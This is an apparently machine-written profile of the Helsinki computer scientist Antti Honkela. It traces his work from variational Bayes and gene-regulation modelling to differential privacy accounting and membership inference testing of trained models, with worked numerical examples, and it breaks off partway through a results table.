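# Antti Honkela: from variational Bayes to differential privacy at Helsinki

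## Career and Bayesian work, from the doctorate to gene regulation

Antti Honkela is a Finnish computer scientist and professor of data science at the University of Helsinki. He studies how machine learning can use data about people, such as medical records, without revealing what any single record contains. Most of his recent work builds on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the output of an analysis hardly depends on any one person's data. For about the first fifteen years of his career, he worked on Bayesian statistics, first developing methods and then using them to study how cells switch their genes on and off.

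Honkela became hooked on Bayesian machine learning when he got a job as a research assistant after one year at university, he said in NVIDIA's interview series *Meet the Researcher*. He worked for Harri Valpola, who later co-founded the company Curious AI, at Helsinki University of Technology, which merged into Aalto University in 2010. The dates below come from Honkela's *Curriculum Vitae* (2019) and, for the full professorship, from his homepage, *Antti Honkela*.

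| Years | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 1999–2001 | Research assistant, Helsinki University of Technology |
| 2001 | Master of Science in Technology, major in mathematics |
| 2001–2005 | Research scientist in the same laboratory |
| 2005 | Doctor of Science in Technology |
| 2005–2010 | Postdoctoral researcher at the same university |
| 2007, 2009–2010, 2013 | Visiting researcher, University of Manchester (13 months in all) |
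| 2011–2012 | Senior researcher, Helsinki Institute for Information Technology (HIIT) |
| 2012–2017 | Academy Research Fellow, HIIT |
| 2016–2018 | Assistant professor, University of Helsinki |
| 2019–2022 | Associate professor of data science, University of Helsinki |
| 2023– | Full professor |

HIIT is a research institute with staff at both the University of Helsinki and Aalto. Honkela held the assistant professorship jointly in the department of mathematics and statistics and the department of public health. In December 2025 the University of Helsinki's *People* page for his research group listed him as professor, coordinating professor of the privacy and security programme at the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), and leader of the privacy work in ELSA, a European research network on secure and safe AI.

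### Variational Bayes

Bayesian inference means updating a probability distribution over unknown quantities in the light of data. The unknowns, written θ, might be the weights of a neural network or the rate at which a molecule decays. Before looking at the data X, the modeller writes down a prior p(θ) and a likelihood p(X | θ), the probability of the data for each value of θ. Bayes' rule then gives the updated distribution, the posterior:

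p(θ | X) = p(X | θ) p(θ) / p(X)

Computing the denominator p(X), the "evidence", requires adding up the numerator over every possible value of θ, which nobody can do with hundreds of unknowns. Keeping only the most probable θ takes less computation, but that value can lie at the tip of a very narrow peak that holds hardly any of the posterior probability, as Aalto University explains on a page about the methods of Honkela's old group. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids this by drawing random samples from the whole posterior, but the group often found that it took too much computation for its problems.

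Variational Bayes approximates the posterior, p(θ | X), with the closest distribution q(θ) from a simpler family, often one in which all the unknowns are independent Gaussians. "Closest" means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, under q, of log q(θ) − log p(θ | X). The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

On the face of it this is circular, since the divergence contains the very posterior that nobody can compute. An identity gets round the problem. For any θ at all, log p(X) = log p(X, θ) − log p(θ | X). Add and subtract log q(θ), take the average under q, and the result is

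log p(X) = L(q) + KL(q ‖ p(θ | X)), where L(q) = E_q[log p(X, θ) − log q(θ)].

L(q) depends on the model only through the joint probability p(X, θ), which the modeller specified at the start. The left-hand side, log p(X), does not depend on q, so raising L lowers the divergence by the same amount. A computer can therefore move q towards the posterior by raising L, without having to calculate the posterior itself. Because the divergence cannot be negative, L never exceeds log p(X), so it can stand in for the evidence when comparing models.

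The price of the simplification shows up in a small example. Take a posterior over two unknowns, each with variance 1, and with a correlation of 0.9 between them. On a plot it is a narrow ridge along the diagonal. Now approximate it by two independent Gaussians centred in the right place, both with variance v. The divergence works out as

KL = v/0.19 − 1 − log v + ½ log 0.19,

where 0.19 is 1 − 0.9². The slope is 1/0.19 − 1/v, so the minimum lies at v = 0.19. (The general updating rule for Gaussian approximations that Honkela, Raiko and colleagues (2010) use in *Approximate Riemannian Conjugate Gradient Learning for Fixed-Form Variational Bayes* gives the same number.) The true variance is 1. The approximation is therefore badly overconfident: an interval that ought to contain an unknown with 95% probability contains it with about 61%.

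Putting in the correct variances by hand would make the approximation worse by the method's own criterion, raising the divergence from 0.83 to 3.43. The KL divergence increases sharply when q places probability where the posterior has almost none, and a circular distribution with unit variances extends far beyond the sides of the ridge. The method instead gives each unknown the variance it would have if the other were already known. Aalto's page describes the variances of the approximation as a measure of how reliable the estimates are, but for strongly correlated unknowns they overstate that reliability.

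L can also be interpreted in terms of message length, which is the subject of Honkela and Valpola's *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (2004). Suppose a sender wants to transmit the data X to a receiver who has the same model. The sender draws a value of θ at random from q, encodes it, and then encodes X given that θ. This takes E_q[−log p(θ) − log p(X | θ)] units on average. Many other values of θ would also have worked, so the sender can use the bits of a second message to choose among them. The receiver decodes θ and then X, runs the same learning algorithm on X to reconstruct q, and recovers the second message's bits from the choice of θ. Those bits account for E_q[−log q(θ)] units on average, and subtracting them leaves a net message length for X of exactly −L(q).

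Raising L therefore shortens the message, which is shortest, at −log p(X), when q equals the true posterior. Wallace introduced the scheme in 1990, and Hinton and van Camp later named it. Honkela and Valpola say they offer no new algorithms or theorems. They used the idea to find out what had gone wrong in a model, which they needed to do for the problem Honkela was then writing a thesis about.

### The thesis: unmixing signals

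Blind source separation is the task of recovering hidden signals from recordings in which they overlap, without knowing how they were mixed. A standard example is separating the voices of several people talking in a room with several microphones. Standard methods assume that the signals add up in fixed proportions. Honkela's 2005 doctoral thesis, *Advances in variational Bayesian nonlinear blind source separation*, drops that assumption. It models the observations as x = f(s) + noise, where s stands for the hidden sources and f is a neural network, and uses variational Bayes to estimate the sources and the network's weights together. Because this model is so flexible, many combinations of s and f fit the same recordings, so the prior and the averaging over uncertainty have to constrain the solution.

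The thesis consists of seven papers, and Honkela describes much of the work in it as making existing methods faster and more stable. One improvement concerned the evaluation of L, which requires computing how the network transforms a Gaussian distribution. Earlier versions replaced the network with a straight-line approximation around the mean, which works for a narrow Gaussian but fails for a wide one, making the learning unstable. In a 2005 paper, Honkela and Valpola instead evaluated the network at several well-chosen points spread across the distribution. According to Aalto University, this gave significantly more accurate values with almost the same amount of computation.

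The message-length view was useful in the same setting. L splits into one code length per variable, so a researcher can see how much space each part of a model takes up. A layered version of the separation model had performed unexpectedly poorly, and the code lengths showed why. Helper variables in the middle layer, which were there only to compute the nonlinear mapping, took up about as much code as the sources and had in effect become the sources. Honkela and Valpola reported that temporarily constraining these variables early in training led to significantly better solutions.

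They also tested for overfitting, using only 400 samples of 300-dimensional data containing three real signals. Both methods started from the correct answer. FastICA, a standard algorithm, moved away from it towards signals that were nearly zero except for isolated spikes, and ended with correlations to the true sources of 0.19, 0.27 and 0.24. The message-length method stayed at 0.86, 0.66 and 0.94. A source that explains only one sample takes as many bits to describe as it saves, so adding it doesn't shorten the message.

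This protection is limited because a short description can still be wrong if the model is wrong. In the same paper, the method produced artificial "bumps" on magnetic recordings of brain activity, signals active for one short stretch and silent otherwise. The bumps did shorten the message. The recordings were correlated over time, but the model did not account for time, so the best it could do was split the series into segments.

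### Natural gradients

This work was slow, and Honkela told NVIDIA that training neural networks in the early 2000s took weeks. From 2007 to 2010, he worked on one cause of the delay.

Gradient methods improve q by moving its parameters in the direction that raises L fastest. This tends to be slow in a model with hidden variables. The gradient for a parameter shared by all observations grows with the number of observations, while the gradient for a hidden variable attached to one observation stays the same size. Steps small enough not to overshoot the shared parameters therefore hardly change the hidden variables.

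A natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much the distribution changes, rather than how much its parameters change. If the mean of a Gaussian shifts by 0.1, the old and new curves barely overlap when the variance is 0.0001 but are nearly identical when it is 100. The Fisher information measures this sensitivity, and for the mean of a Gaussian it is 1/v, where v is the variance. Dividing the ordinary gradient by it means multiplying by v, so the algorithm takes longer steps where the distribution is more uncertain.

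Shun-ichi Amari applied natural gradients to learning in the 1990s, using the geometry of the model's predictions, which produces large, unwieldy matrices. In 2007, Honkela, Tornio and colleagues proposed using the geometry of the approximation q instead. Since q usually treats most unknowns as independent, its matrix is mostly diagonal and takes very little computation to invert. The 2010 paper combined this approach with conjugate gradients, which take the previous step into account when choosing the next direction.

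On artificial data from a mixture of five Gaussian clusters, ordinary conjugate gradients took more than ten times as long as the new method. On 1,000 samples of speech, with a nonlinear model of how the sound evolves, the new method was more than ten times faster than an earlier hand-tuned algorithm, and every run of ordinary conjugate gradients was still far from finished at the 72-hour limit. Honkela and colleagues describe the speedup over conventional gradient methods as "several orders of magnitude". That may well be true of the speech model, but the ratio can't be calculated from unfinished runs, and the figure they state is "more than 10".

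The gain also depends on the problem. On models simple enough for the standard algorithm, variational expectation maximisation, the new method outperformed it when the clusters overlapped and did slightly worse when they were well separated. In one of the three models tested, natural gradients without the conjugate directions were slower than conjugate gradients alone.

When NVIDIA asked Honkela which breakthroughs he was most proud of, he included this one among the older results and said that natural gradients in variational inference had opened the way to later advances in stochastic variational inference and Bayesian deep learning. Some of the credit belongs to Masa-aki Sato, who showed in 2001, as the 2010 paper acknowledges, that the standard algorithm can be interpreted as a natural gradient method. Honkela's group turned that insight into a practical tool for models where the standard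 algorithm does not exist.

### Curves nobody measured: gene regulation

Honkela told NVIDIA that after his doctorate he struggled to find an application for his methods. He met Eric Mjolsness, a professor, at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and Mjolsness told him that some of his models might be perfect for gene regulation. Honkela went on to spend periods in Manchester, where Neil Lawrence and Magnus Rattray were working on the same kind of problem.

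A cell uses a gene by copying it into messenger RNA (mRNA) and building a protein from that copy. Proteins called transcription factors bind to DNA and turn other genes up or down. Biologists want to know which genes a given factor controls. They can measure mRNA for thousands of genes at once, but typically at only a handful of time points, and they usually don't measure the factor's activity.

The model that Honkela, Milo and colleagues set out in *Ranking of Gene Regulators through Differential Equations and Gaussian Processes* is production minus decay:

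dm(t)/dt = b + s·p(t) − d·m(t)

Here m is the amount of a gene's mRNA, p the activity of the transcription factor, s the gene's sensitivity to it, b a background rate of production and d the decay rate. The decay term makes this better than looking for genes whose curves resemble the regulator's. A gene's mRNA level follows p closely if the mRNA decays quickly, but builds up and peaks much later if it decays slowly. In the slow case, the gene's curve may hardly correlate with the regulator's even though the regulator drives the gene.

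Honkela and his co-workers modelled the unknown curve p(t) with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. The function's values at any set of time points have a joint Gaussian distribution. The covariance between two values shrinks as their time points move apart, in this case in proportion to exp(−(t − t′)²/2ℓ²), where the length ℓ controls how smooth the curve is. With this model, the researchers did not have to decide in advance whether p rises once, oscillates or decays.

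The two parts fit together unusually well because the equation is linear. Its solution m(t) is a weighted integral of past values of p, and a weighted integral of a Gaussian process is again a Gaussian process. One can therefore average over every possible curve p exactly, with pen and paper, without a variational approximation. The resulting formulas contain many differences between error functions, which computers easily get wrong through rounding. Honkela mentioned to NVIDIA a numerically stable way to evaluate these differences. This small technique made several major papers possible, and other people have since ported it to many programming languages.

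Honkela, Girardot and colleagues (2010) applied the approach in *Model-based Method for Transcription Factor Target Identification with Limited Data*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They fitted the equation to each candidate gene in turn and ranked the genes by how probable the data were under the fitted model. They tested the method on Twist and Mef2, two transcription factors that control the development of the mesoderm, a tissue layer, in fruit fly embryos. They then checked the rankings against independent evidence of where on the genome the factors physically bind and which genes change in mutant flies that lack the factor. The top-ranked genes were significantly enriched for both kinds of evidence. For Twist, whose targets have very diverse curves, the model did significantly better than ranking by correlation. It was also comparable or superior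 to ranking genes by how much they changed in the mutants, even though the model used only data from normal flies. In Aalto's press release, *Scientists develop a new computational method to uncover gene regulation* (2010), Honkela presented this as evidence that data-driven modelling benefits from physical ideas.

The method relies on strong assumptions, which Honkela and colleagues list: factors do not act together, the response never saturates, and there are no other layers of control. They also tried running the method backwards, from a gene to its regulator. They took Gata3, a gene important for hearing, measured at six time points in two cultures of mouse inner-ear cells, and ranked 268 probes as possible regulators. The top ten included Six1, a plausible candidate because mice without it have a cochlea with no hair cells. But the curves produced when gene A activates gene B can look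 identical to those produced when B represses A, so the ranking can suggest what to test next but cannot confirm a regulator. Titsias, Honkela and colleagues (2012) addressed the single-factor restriction in *Identifying targets of multiple co-regulating transcription factors from expression time-series*, noting that methods that ignore interactions may lose accuracy.

The most detailed of these studies is a second PNAS paper, by Honkela, Peltonen and colleagues (2015), *Genome-wide modelling of transcription kinetics reveals patterns of RNA production delays*. It concerns the time between the moment the cell's copying machinery, RNA polymerase, reaches the end of a gene and the moment the finished mRNA appears. In between, the cell has to splice the copy, cutting out the stretches that do not code for protein. The team added the delay, Δ, to the equation:

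dm(t)/dt = β·p(t − Δ) − α·m(t)

They gave breast cancer cells the hormone estradiol and measured polymerase and mRNA from the same population at ten time points between 0 and 1,280 minutes, with the times doubling from 10 minutes onward. This time they used MCMC, which was feasible with only about ten parameters per gene, to get a full posterior distribution for each delay.

Distinguishing a delay from slow decay is important because both make mRNA peak later. The curves for the gene ECE1 look delayed, but in the model most of the lag comes from long-lived mRNA. In simulations where the true values were known, the estimated delay was off by less than 10 minutes, although the decay rates were hard to estimate precisely.

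Of 1,814 genes with reliable fits, 204 (11%) had an estimated delay of more than 20 minutes, based on the median of each posterior. For 98 genes, a little over 5%, the probability of a delay longer than 20 minutes was at least 75%. Long delays were more common in short genes, and in those genes unspliced material built up towards the far end at later times. Honkela and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that splicing was the bottleneck, since the polymerase finishes copying a short gene before splicing is complete. For 260 genes, the delay was longer than the estimated time needed to copy the whole gene. The results come from one cell line and one hormone, though a separate study of a different signal had found delays of similar size.

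### Predicting which drugs work

Honkela's other biological result from these years came from the 2012 NCI-DREAM challenge, in which research teams used molecular measurements of cancer cells to predict how the cells respond to drugs. *An Ensemble Based Top Performing Approach for NCI-DREAM Drug Sensitivity Prediction Challenge* describes the first part, on single drugs. This part used 53 cell lines, 48 of them breast cancers, and 31 anonymously labelled compounds. Teams received gene activity, mutations, protein levels and other data for all the lines, but drug responses for only 35. They had to rank the remaining 18 from most to least sensitive.

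According to *DREAMTools*, a software package for rerunning such contests, the organisers scored 28 of the drugs with a variant of the concordance index that allowed for noise in the measurements. The concordance index is the share of pairs that a ranking puts in the right order. Honkela's curriculum vitae lists him as a member of the best-performing team in this part. *A link prediction approach to cancer drug sensitivity prediction* describes the winning entry among 44 algorithms as a probabilistic nonlinear regression that combined several of the data types. The test set was 18 cell lines, so the result is no great guide to how well anyone could predict a patient's response. Data on real patients would help, but hospitals cannot share them freely, and in 2019 Honkela's group published a way to do the same kind of prediction under differential privacy.

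## Differential privacy and the counting of privacy loss

Honkela moved into privacy research in the mid-2010s, while still working on genes. He told NVIDIA that the move linked his research to his long-term interest in digital human rights and his solid background in mathematics. He also expected privacy to become a significant bottleneck for machine learning in health.

The grants listed in Honkela's curriculum vitae show when he turned to privacy research. From 2014 to 2016 he coordinated PRIGENDA, a three-partner project on "privacy-aware retrieval and modelling of genomic data". Another three-partner project, "Privacy-aware data science", followed from 2016 to 2018. His group's share of the funding for the two projects was about €255,000. The change was gradual, since a larger grant of €538,688 funded work from 2017 to 2021 on modelling how the botulism bacterium regulates its toxin.

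Since 2017 Honkela has coordinated the privacy and security programme at FCAI, which Aalto University, the University of Helsinki and the research centre VTT set up. The programme develops privacy-preserving machine learning, mostly based on differential privacy, and cryptographic methods to protect training and prediction. According to FCAI's *Privacy-preserving and secure AI*, strong privacy should also ease the shortage of data by encouraging people to share more. Eleven research groups take part, six from Helsinki and five from Aalto. In a 2020 overview, FCAI also covered attackers who steal or evade models, but said the focus was mainly on privacy for the time being.

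### What the guarantee promises

Differential privacy is a property of a procedure. Call the procedure M. It takes a dataset, makes some random choices and produces an output, which may be a statistic, a table or a trained model. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

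Randomised response, an old survey technique, shows how randomness achieves this. Each person answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 3/4 and gives the opposite answer otherwise. A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no, so ε is log 3, about 1.1, and δ is zero. The answer can multiply an observer's prior odds by at most three.

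Most of the methods below add Gaussian noise instead. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of patients with some diagnosis. One person can change the count by at most 1, so the count has a "sensitivity" of 1. The hospital adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10. If the true count is 413 with a certain patient and 412 without, a published figure of 425 is 1.13 times as probable with the patient in the data as without. The logarithm of this ratio, here 0.125, is the privacy loss. A figure of 500 would give a loss of 0.875, and higher figures would give more, without limit. Such figures almost never occur, but no finite ε bounds the loss for all of them, so Gaussian noise needs a δ above zero.

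δ has to be very small. A procedure that picked one record at random out of N and published it in full would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, accordingly prefer a δ below 1/N. With that settled, the guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows, and nothing anyone does to the output afterwards can weaken it.

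### Training with noisy gradients

A trained neural network is harder to protect than a count, because nobody has a useful limit on how far a single record can shift its parameters. Noise added to the finished parameters would have to be large enough for the worst case, which would ruin the model. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) therefore adds noise during training. Others had proposed early versions before Abadi and colleagues developed the one that became standard.

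At each step the algorithm picks each record with a small probability q and computes a separate gradient for each picked record. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. Then it sums the gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, divides by the expected number of picked records and moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Because of the shortening, adding or removing one record changes the sum by at most C, so the sum has a known sensitivity, like the hospital's count. Ordinary training often shortens only the average gradient, which doesn't limit one record's influence on that average. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who has the finished parameters, knows how the training worked and controls all the other records.

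Honkela's group applied the idea to Bayesian inference. In 2016 Jälkö, Dikmen and Honkela published a version of variational Bayes that clips the gradients used to fit the approximation q and adds noise to them.

### Data that no single party holds

All of this assumes that a trusted party holds the data and adds the noise. In *Differentially Private Bayesian Learning on Distributed Data* (2017), Heikkilä, Lagerspetz and colleagues, including Honkela, set out to remove that party. They noticed that many private learning methods need only a noisy sum over people. In Bayesian linear regression, for example, the posterior depends on the data only through sums of products, 65 of them with ten predictors.

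If each of N participants added the full amount of noise to their own contribution, the total noise variance would be N times what a trusted holder needs. In the 2017 method, each participant adds only a small share of the noise. They then split the noisy value into pieces that look like random numbers and send each piece to a different server. Someone with the noisy value 7.3 might send 52.1, −81.4 and 36.6 to three servers. Each server publishes the total of the pieces it receives, and these totals add up to the noisy sum that the model needs.

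Each participant should add noise with 1/(N − 1) of the required variance, rather than 1/N, because participants know their own noise and can subtract it. If up to T participants might collude or drop out, the share rises to 1/(N − T − 1). With 1,000 participants, the correction raises the total variance by 0.1% if everyone is honest, and by 11% if up to 100 might collude or drop out.

They also clipped extreme values to a narrower range, which discards some information but reduces the sensitivity. For linear regression, halving the range of every variable cuts the necessary noise to a quarter. Finding a good range uses part of the privacy budget, so it was not obvious in advance that clipping would help overall.

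The drug-response test used data on 940 cancer cell lines and 265 drugs, and treated each cell line's data as if a separate party held it. The model predicted the response to each drug from the activity of ten genes. The researchers measured how well it ranked 100 cell lines left out of training, and repeated the test 30 times. The distributed method did about as well as the same method with a trusted data holder, and cutting back extreme values clearly helped. In a separate speed test with simulated data, summing ten numbers from each of 100,000 participants took about nine seconds on ten servers, not counting encryption.

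The distributed set-up itself therefore causes almost no loss of accuracy, but the noise still reduces it. FCAI reported that a later drug-prediction method from the group achieved results similar to non-private ones when it had four times as much data.

In HIIT's *New AI method keeps data private*, Honkela said, "Previously you needed one party with unrestricted access to all the data." That is right, but the method still requires trust that at least one server will not collude with the others and that everyone will send honest values. The 2017 method also treats the noisy sums as exact when computing the posterior, which makes the posterior look more certain than it should. Honkela told NVIDIA that he was excited about later work, led by Tejas Kulkarni of Aalto, that treats the privacy noise as another source of uncertainty.

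### Adding up the loss

Suppose the hospital publishes 100 counts, each with sensitivity 1 and noise 10, and the same patient could appear in all of them. The simplest accounting rule adds up the εs and the δs. To keep the total δ at 10⁻⁵, each release gets a δ of 10⁻⁷, for which the smallest valid ε is 0.447. The total ε is then 44.7, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful privacy, since e^44.7 is more than ten billion billion.

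The rule is too pessimistic because it counts the worst case for all 100 releases. For one of these counts, the privacy loss follows a bell curve with mean 0.005 and standard deviation 0.1, so a loss of 0.447 is more than four standard deviations above the mean. Over 100 releases, high and low losses largely cancel. The total has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, instead of the 10 it would have without this cancellation.

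For Gaussian noise there is an exact formula, which Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, take from earlier work by Dong and colleagues:

δ(ε) = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and μ is the sensitivity divided by the noise. Each release has μ = 0.1. The combined μ is the square root of the sum of the squared μs, which is 1 for 100 releases. At δ = 10⁻⁵ the formula gives ε = 4.38, a tenth of the simple sum.

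The better calculation lowers the provable limit on the privacy loss from the 100 counts, but the real loss stays the same. Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019) warn in *That which we call private* against mistaking the tighter limit for added safety. The better calculation helps when someone chooses how much noise to add. A hospital that wanted to promise ε = 4.38 and knew only the simple rule would need noise of about 90 on every count instead of 10.

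DP-SGD has no such formula, because each record takes part in a step only with probability q, so the privacy loss no longer follows a bell curve. Abadi and colleagues instead tracked bounds on the moments of the loss, which add up from step to step. For 10,000 steps with q = 1%, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, they got an ε of 1.26, compared with 9.34 from the best earlier theorem. Their bound was still somewhat loose, particularly when there were few steps.

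Koskela, Jälkö and Honkela (2019), in *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT*, calculated the whole distribution of the loss instead of bounding it. Losses from separate steps add up, and the distribution of a sum of independent quantities is the convolution of their distributions. Convolving thousands of times directly would be slow. The fast Fourier transform (FFT) turns convolution into multiplication, so the computer puts the one-step distribution on a grid, transforms it, raises each entry to the power k for k steps, and transforms back. With ω(s) as the density of the total loss, the answer is

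δ(ε) = ∫ (1 − e^(ε−s)) ω(s) ds, taken over all losses s above ε.

The calculation is run in both directions, with the person's record present and with it absent, and the larger δ is used. For 10,000 steps with q = 1%, σ = 1.5 and ε = 1, δ was 0.0496, and its first ten decimal places stayed the same with 400,000 or more grid points.

That is convincing numerically, but the size of the grid error was only estimated, and a privacy guarantee needs a strict bound. Koskela, Jälkö and colleagues (2020) provided one in *Tight Differential Privacy for Discrete-Valued Mechanisms and for the Subsampled Gaussian Mechanism*. Rounding every loss up to the next grid point overestimates δ, and rounding down underestimates it. Combined with limits on the error from cutting off the tails, these estimates give strict upper and lower bounds on the true value.

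The 2020 method also handles discrete noise, which matters because computers have finite precision and cannot draw truly continuous noise. For binomial noise, for example, it allowed up to 75% less variance than earlier bounds at the same level of privacy. *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (Koskela and Honkela, 2021) then extended the error analysis to sequences of different steps.

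### Which number to report

Even an exact ε can give the wrong impression. An attacker might want to know whether a certain patient is in the hospital's data and accept some rate of false alarms. The table shows the highest detection rate that each description of the same 100 counts allows.

| What the hospital reports | At 1% false alarms | At 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 44.7, δ = 10⁻⁵ (simple sum) | 100% | 100% |
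| ε = 4.38, δ = 10⁻⁵ (exact composition) | 80% | 99% |
| μ = 1 (the full curve) | 9% | 39% |

The last row gives the true values. The middle row is also correct, but a single pair of ε and δ also fits procedures that leak much more, and a reader who has only that pair must allow for them.

This is the main complaint of Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), with Honkela as last author, in the position paper *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, originally titled *(ε, δ) Considered Harmful*. They give the realistic example of an image classifier trained with DP-SGD at ε = 8. At a 10% false alarm rate, no attack can detect more than 61% of the training records, but the bound calculated from the (ε, δ) pair alone is above 99.9%.

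They also object that ε values are comparable only at the same δ, which researchers usually choose according to the size of the dataset. With Gaussian noise, ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. In *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ!*, Kulynych mentions an informal convention that an ε below 10 is acceptable in machine learning, and this comparison undermines it.

Gomez and colleagues want people to report μ instead. It means that detecting a person is at least as hard as telling, from a single draw, whether a bell curve is centred at 0 or at μ. For procedures that are not purely Gaussian, they use a numerical accountant to compute the full curve of detection rates against false alarms, then take the smallest μ whose guarantee holds everywhere on it. They call their measure of how badly the μ curve fits "regret". If regret is below 0.01, the reported μ overstates an attacker's best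 margin of detections over false alarms by at most two percentage points. For the image classifier, regret was about 0.001, compared with more than 0.2 for the (ε, δ) pair. As a rule of thumb, μ fits DP-SGD well when σ is at least 2 and there are at least 400 steps.

μ is a poor choice for some procedures. It fits randomised response badly, and there may be no finite μ for a procedure known only by one (ε, δ) pair with δ above zero. In such cases Gomez and colleagues recommend reporting the tightest guarantee available as well as the usual ε. They reply to the objection that μ plus regret is just another pair of numbers by arguing that μ is a valid bound whatever the regret. This means μ can be compared across papers, whereas ε can be compared only when the δs match.

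Terada and colleagues, writing in November 2026, see the same problem but would keep the familiar ε scale. For a given false-alarm rate, they find the ε that, with δ = 0, allows the same detection rate as the real guarantee. The 100 hospital counts then have an ε of 2.2 at 1% false alarms and 1.4 at 10%. For the 2020 US census, whose official ε of 19.61 alarmed many people, the values are 4.25 and 3.18. Terada and colleagues also show that μ can rank two procedures in the wrong order when one of them uses Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than Gaussian noise. Their number changes with the chosen false-alarm rate, so a full report needs several values. For DP-SGD, where μ fits almost perfectly, that single number seems the better choice. Practice has changed little so far, and Terada and colleagues still describe reporting ε at a tiny δ as customary.

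### Budgets that change along the way

The accounting so far assumes that the analyst fixes every step in advance, but in practice people look at early results and adjust. A "privacy filter" is a rule that lets them do so and stops the analysis before it exceeds a set budget. In *f-Differential Privacy Filters*, Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026), with Honkela again the last author, prove that the obvious design does not work in general. That design keeps a running total with the FFT method and halts when the next step would exceed the budget.

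In their counterexample, the analyst takes one step and then chooses between two continuations. One consists of two moderately noisy steps, the other of a very noisy step and an almost noiseless one. Which continuation leaks more depends on how many false alarms an attacker accepts. Either would stay within the budget if it were fixed in advance. But if the analyst chooses between them based on the first output, the combination can leak more than the budget allows, even though the running total stays within it.

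If every step uses plain Gaussian noise, adding up the squared μs remains valid. For DP-SGD, analysts must use looser methods. Tran and colleagues offer an approximation that is tighter when q is close to 0 or 1, but it understates the loss at realistic values of q, so it cannot serve as a guarantee. The first author, Thanh-Long Tran, began a doctorate under Honkela and Koskela in 2025, in a collaboration with Nokia Bell Labs described in the University of Helsinki's *A mathematician creates privacy*.

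*Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (Räisä, Koskela and Honkela, 2026) drops the fixed privacy budget. Instead, the analyst sets a minimum accuracy, starts with a lot of noise and reduces it until the result is good enough. The final ε depends on the data, so its value reveals something about them, and the standard definition no longer applies. Other researchers had proposed replacements. Räisä and colleagues checked whether these were immune to post-processing, meaning that nothing done to the output afterwards can weaken the guarantee. The strictest one was, but it does not allow the Gaussian-type noise that practical methods rely on. A popular relaxation allowed that noise but was not immune.

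They therefore developed a definition that has both, using Rényi divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Ghazi and colleagues proposed the same definition in parallel. The definition also lets the analyst check accuracy on a separate private dataset rather than only on the training data. In two trials, one with synthetic data and one with an image classifier, the algorithm lowered the noise until it reached the accuracy target. The drawback is that the people in the data cannot know beforehand how strong their protection will be, and it will be weaker if the data are hard to learn from.

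## Leaks from trained models, and synthetic data

Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about the people in its training data. Ordinary training sets no such limit, so researchers have to measure the leak by attacking models. The cause is memorisation, which Honkela and Samuel Kaski of Aalto University described in an interview with CSC, Finland's scientific computing centre. Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its error on the training records. A typical record has thousands of near-copies, and the model would learn much the same without it. The model can lower its error on an unusual record mainly by fitting that one record, which leaves a trace in the parameters.

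Honkela's example in the University of Helsinki's *AI systems process private data* is a model that suggests replies to staff in a mental health chat service. Patients' data could make the model useful, but the model must never reveal that data.

### Testing whether a record was used

In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's record tries to find out whether it was in the training set. If the training set consists of psychiatric patients' records, a "yes" reveals that the person was a psychiatric patient.

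Honkela's group mostly uses the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues published in 2022. The attacker sees only the model's outputs, but knows what kind of data the developer used and how the training worked. The attacker uses this knowledge to train many imitations, called shadow models, and includes the record in the training data of about half of them. The error on the record is usually lower in the models that trained on it. Suppose the errors in each group follow a bell curve, with a mean of 0.2 for the models that trained on the record, a mean of 0.5 for the others, and a standard deviation of 0.1 for both. If the real model's error is 0.25, that value is about 20 times as probable under the first curve as under the second. The attacker answers "member" when this ratio is above some threshold.

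A higher threshold produces fewer false positives (outsiders wrongly called members) but also fewer true positives (members correctly identified). The group reports the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, because confidently identifying even a few people does harm.

The definition of differential privacy limits every such attack. Let S be the set of outputs for which the attacker answers "member". If the record is in the data, the probability of an output in S is the true positive rate (TPR). If it is not, that probability is the false positive rate (FPR). Putting these into the definition gives

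TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

With ε = 1, a negligible δ and 0.1% false positives, the attacker finds at most about 0.27% of members. At 10% false positives, the limit is 27%. This formula is no longer useful at high false positive rates. Applying the definition to the "not a member" answers gives a second limit, TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − δ − FPR), which is 82% at 50% false positives.

### How much data would protect everyone?

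Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, measured how vulnerable models are to membership inference when trained without differential privacy. The study, a collaboration with Kyoto University, appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. The researchers took a Vision Transformer with 86 million parameters and a ResNet-50 with 24 million, both image models that other groups had trained on a large public collection, and fine-tuned them on smaller datasets. In most experiments, they trained only a new final layer. They trained 257 models per experiment and attacked each one using the other 256 as shadow models.

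The table gives median results for the Vision Transformer with the fewest and the most examples per class. Random guessing would find 0.1% of members.

| Dataset | Classes | Examples per class | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
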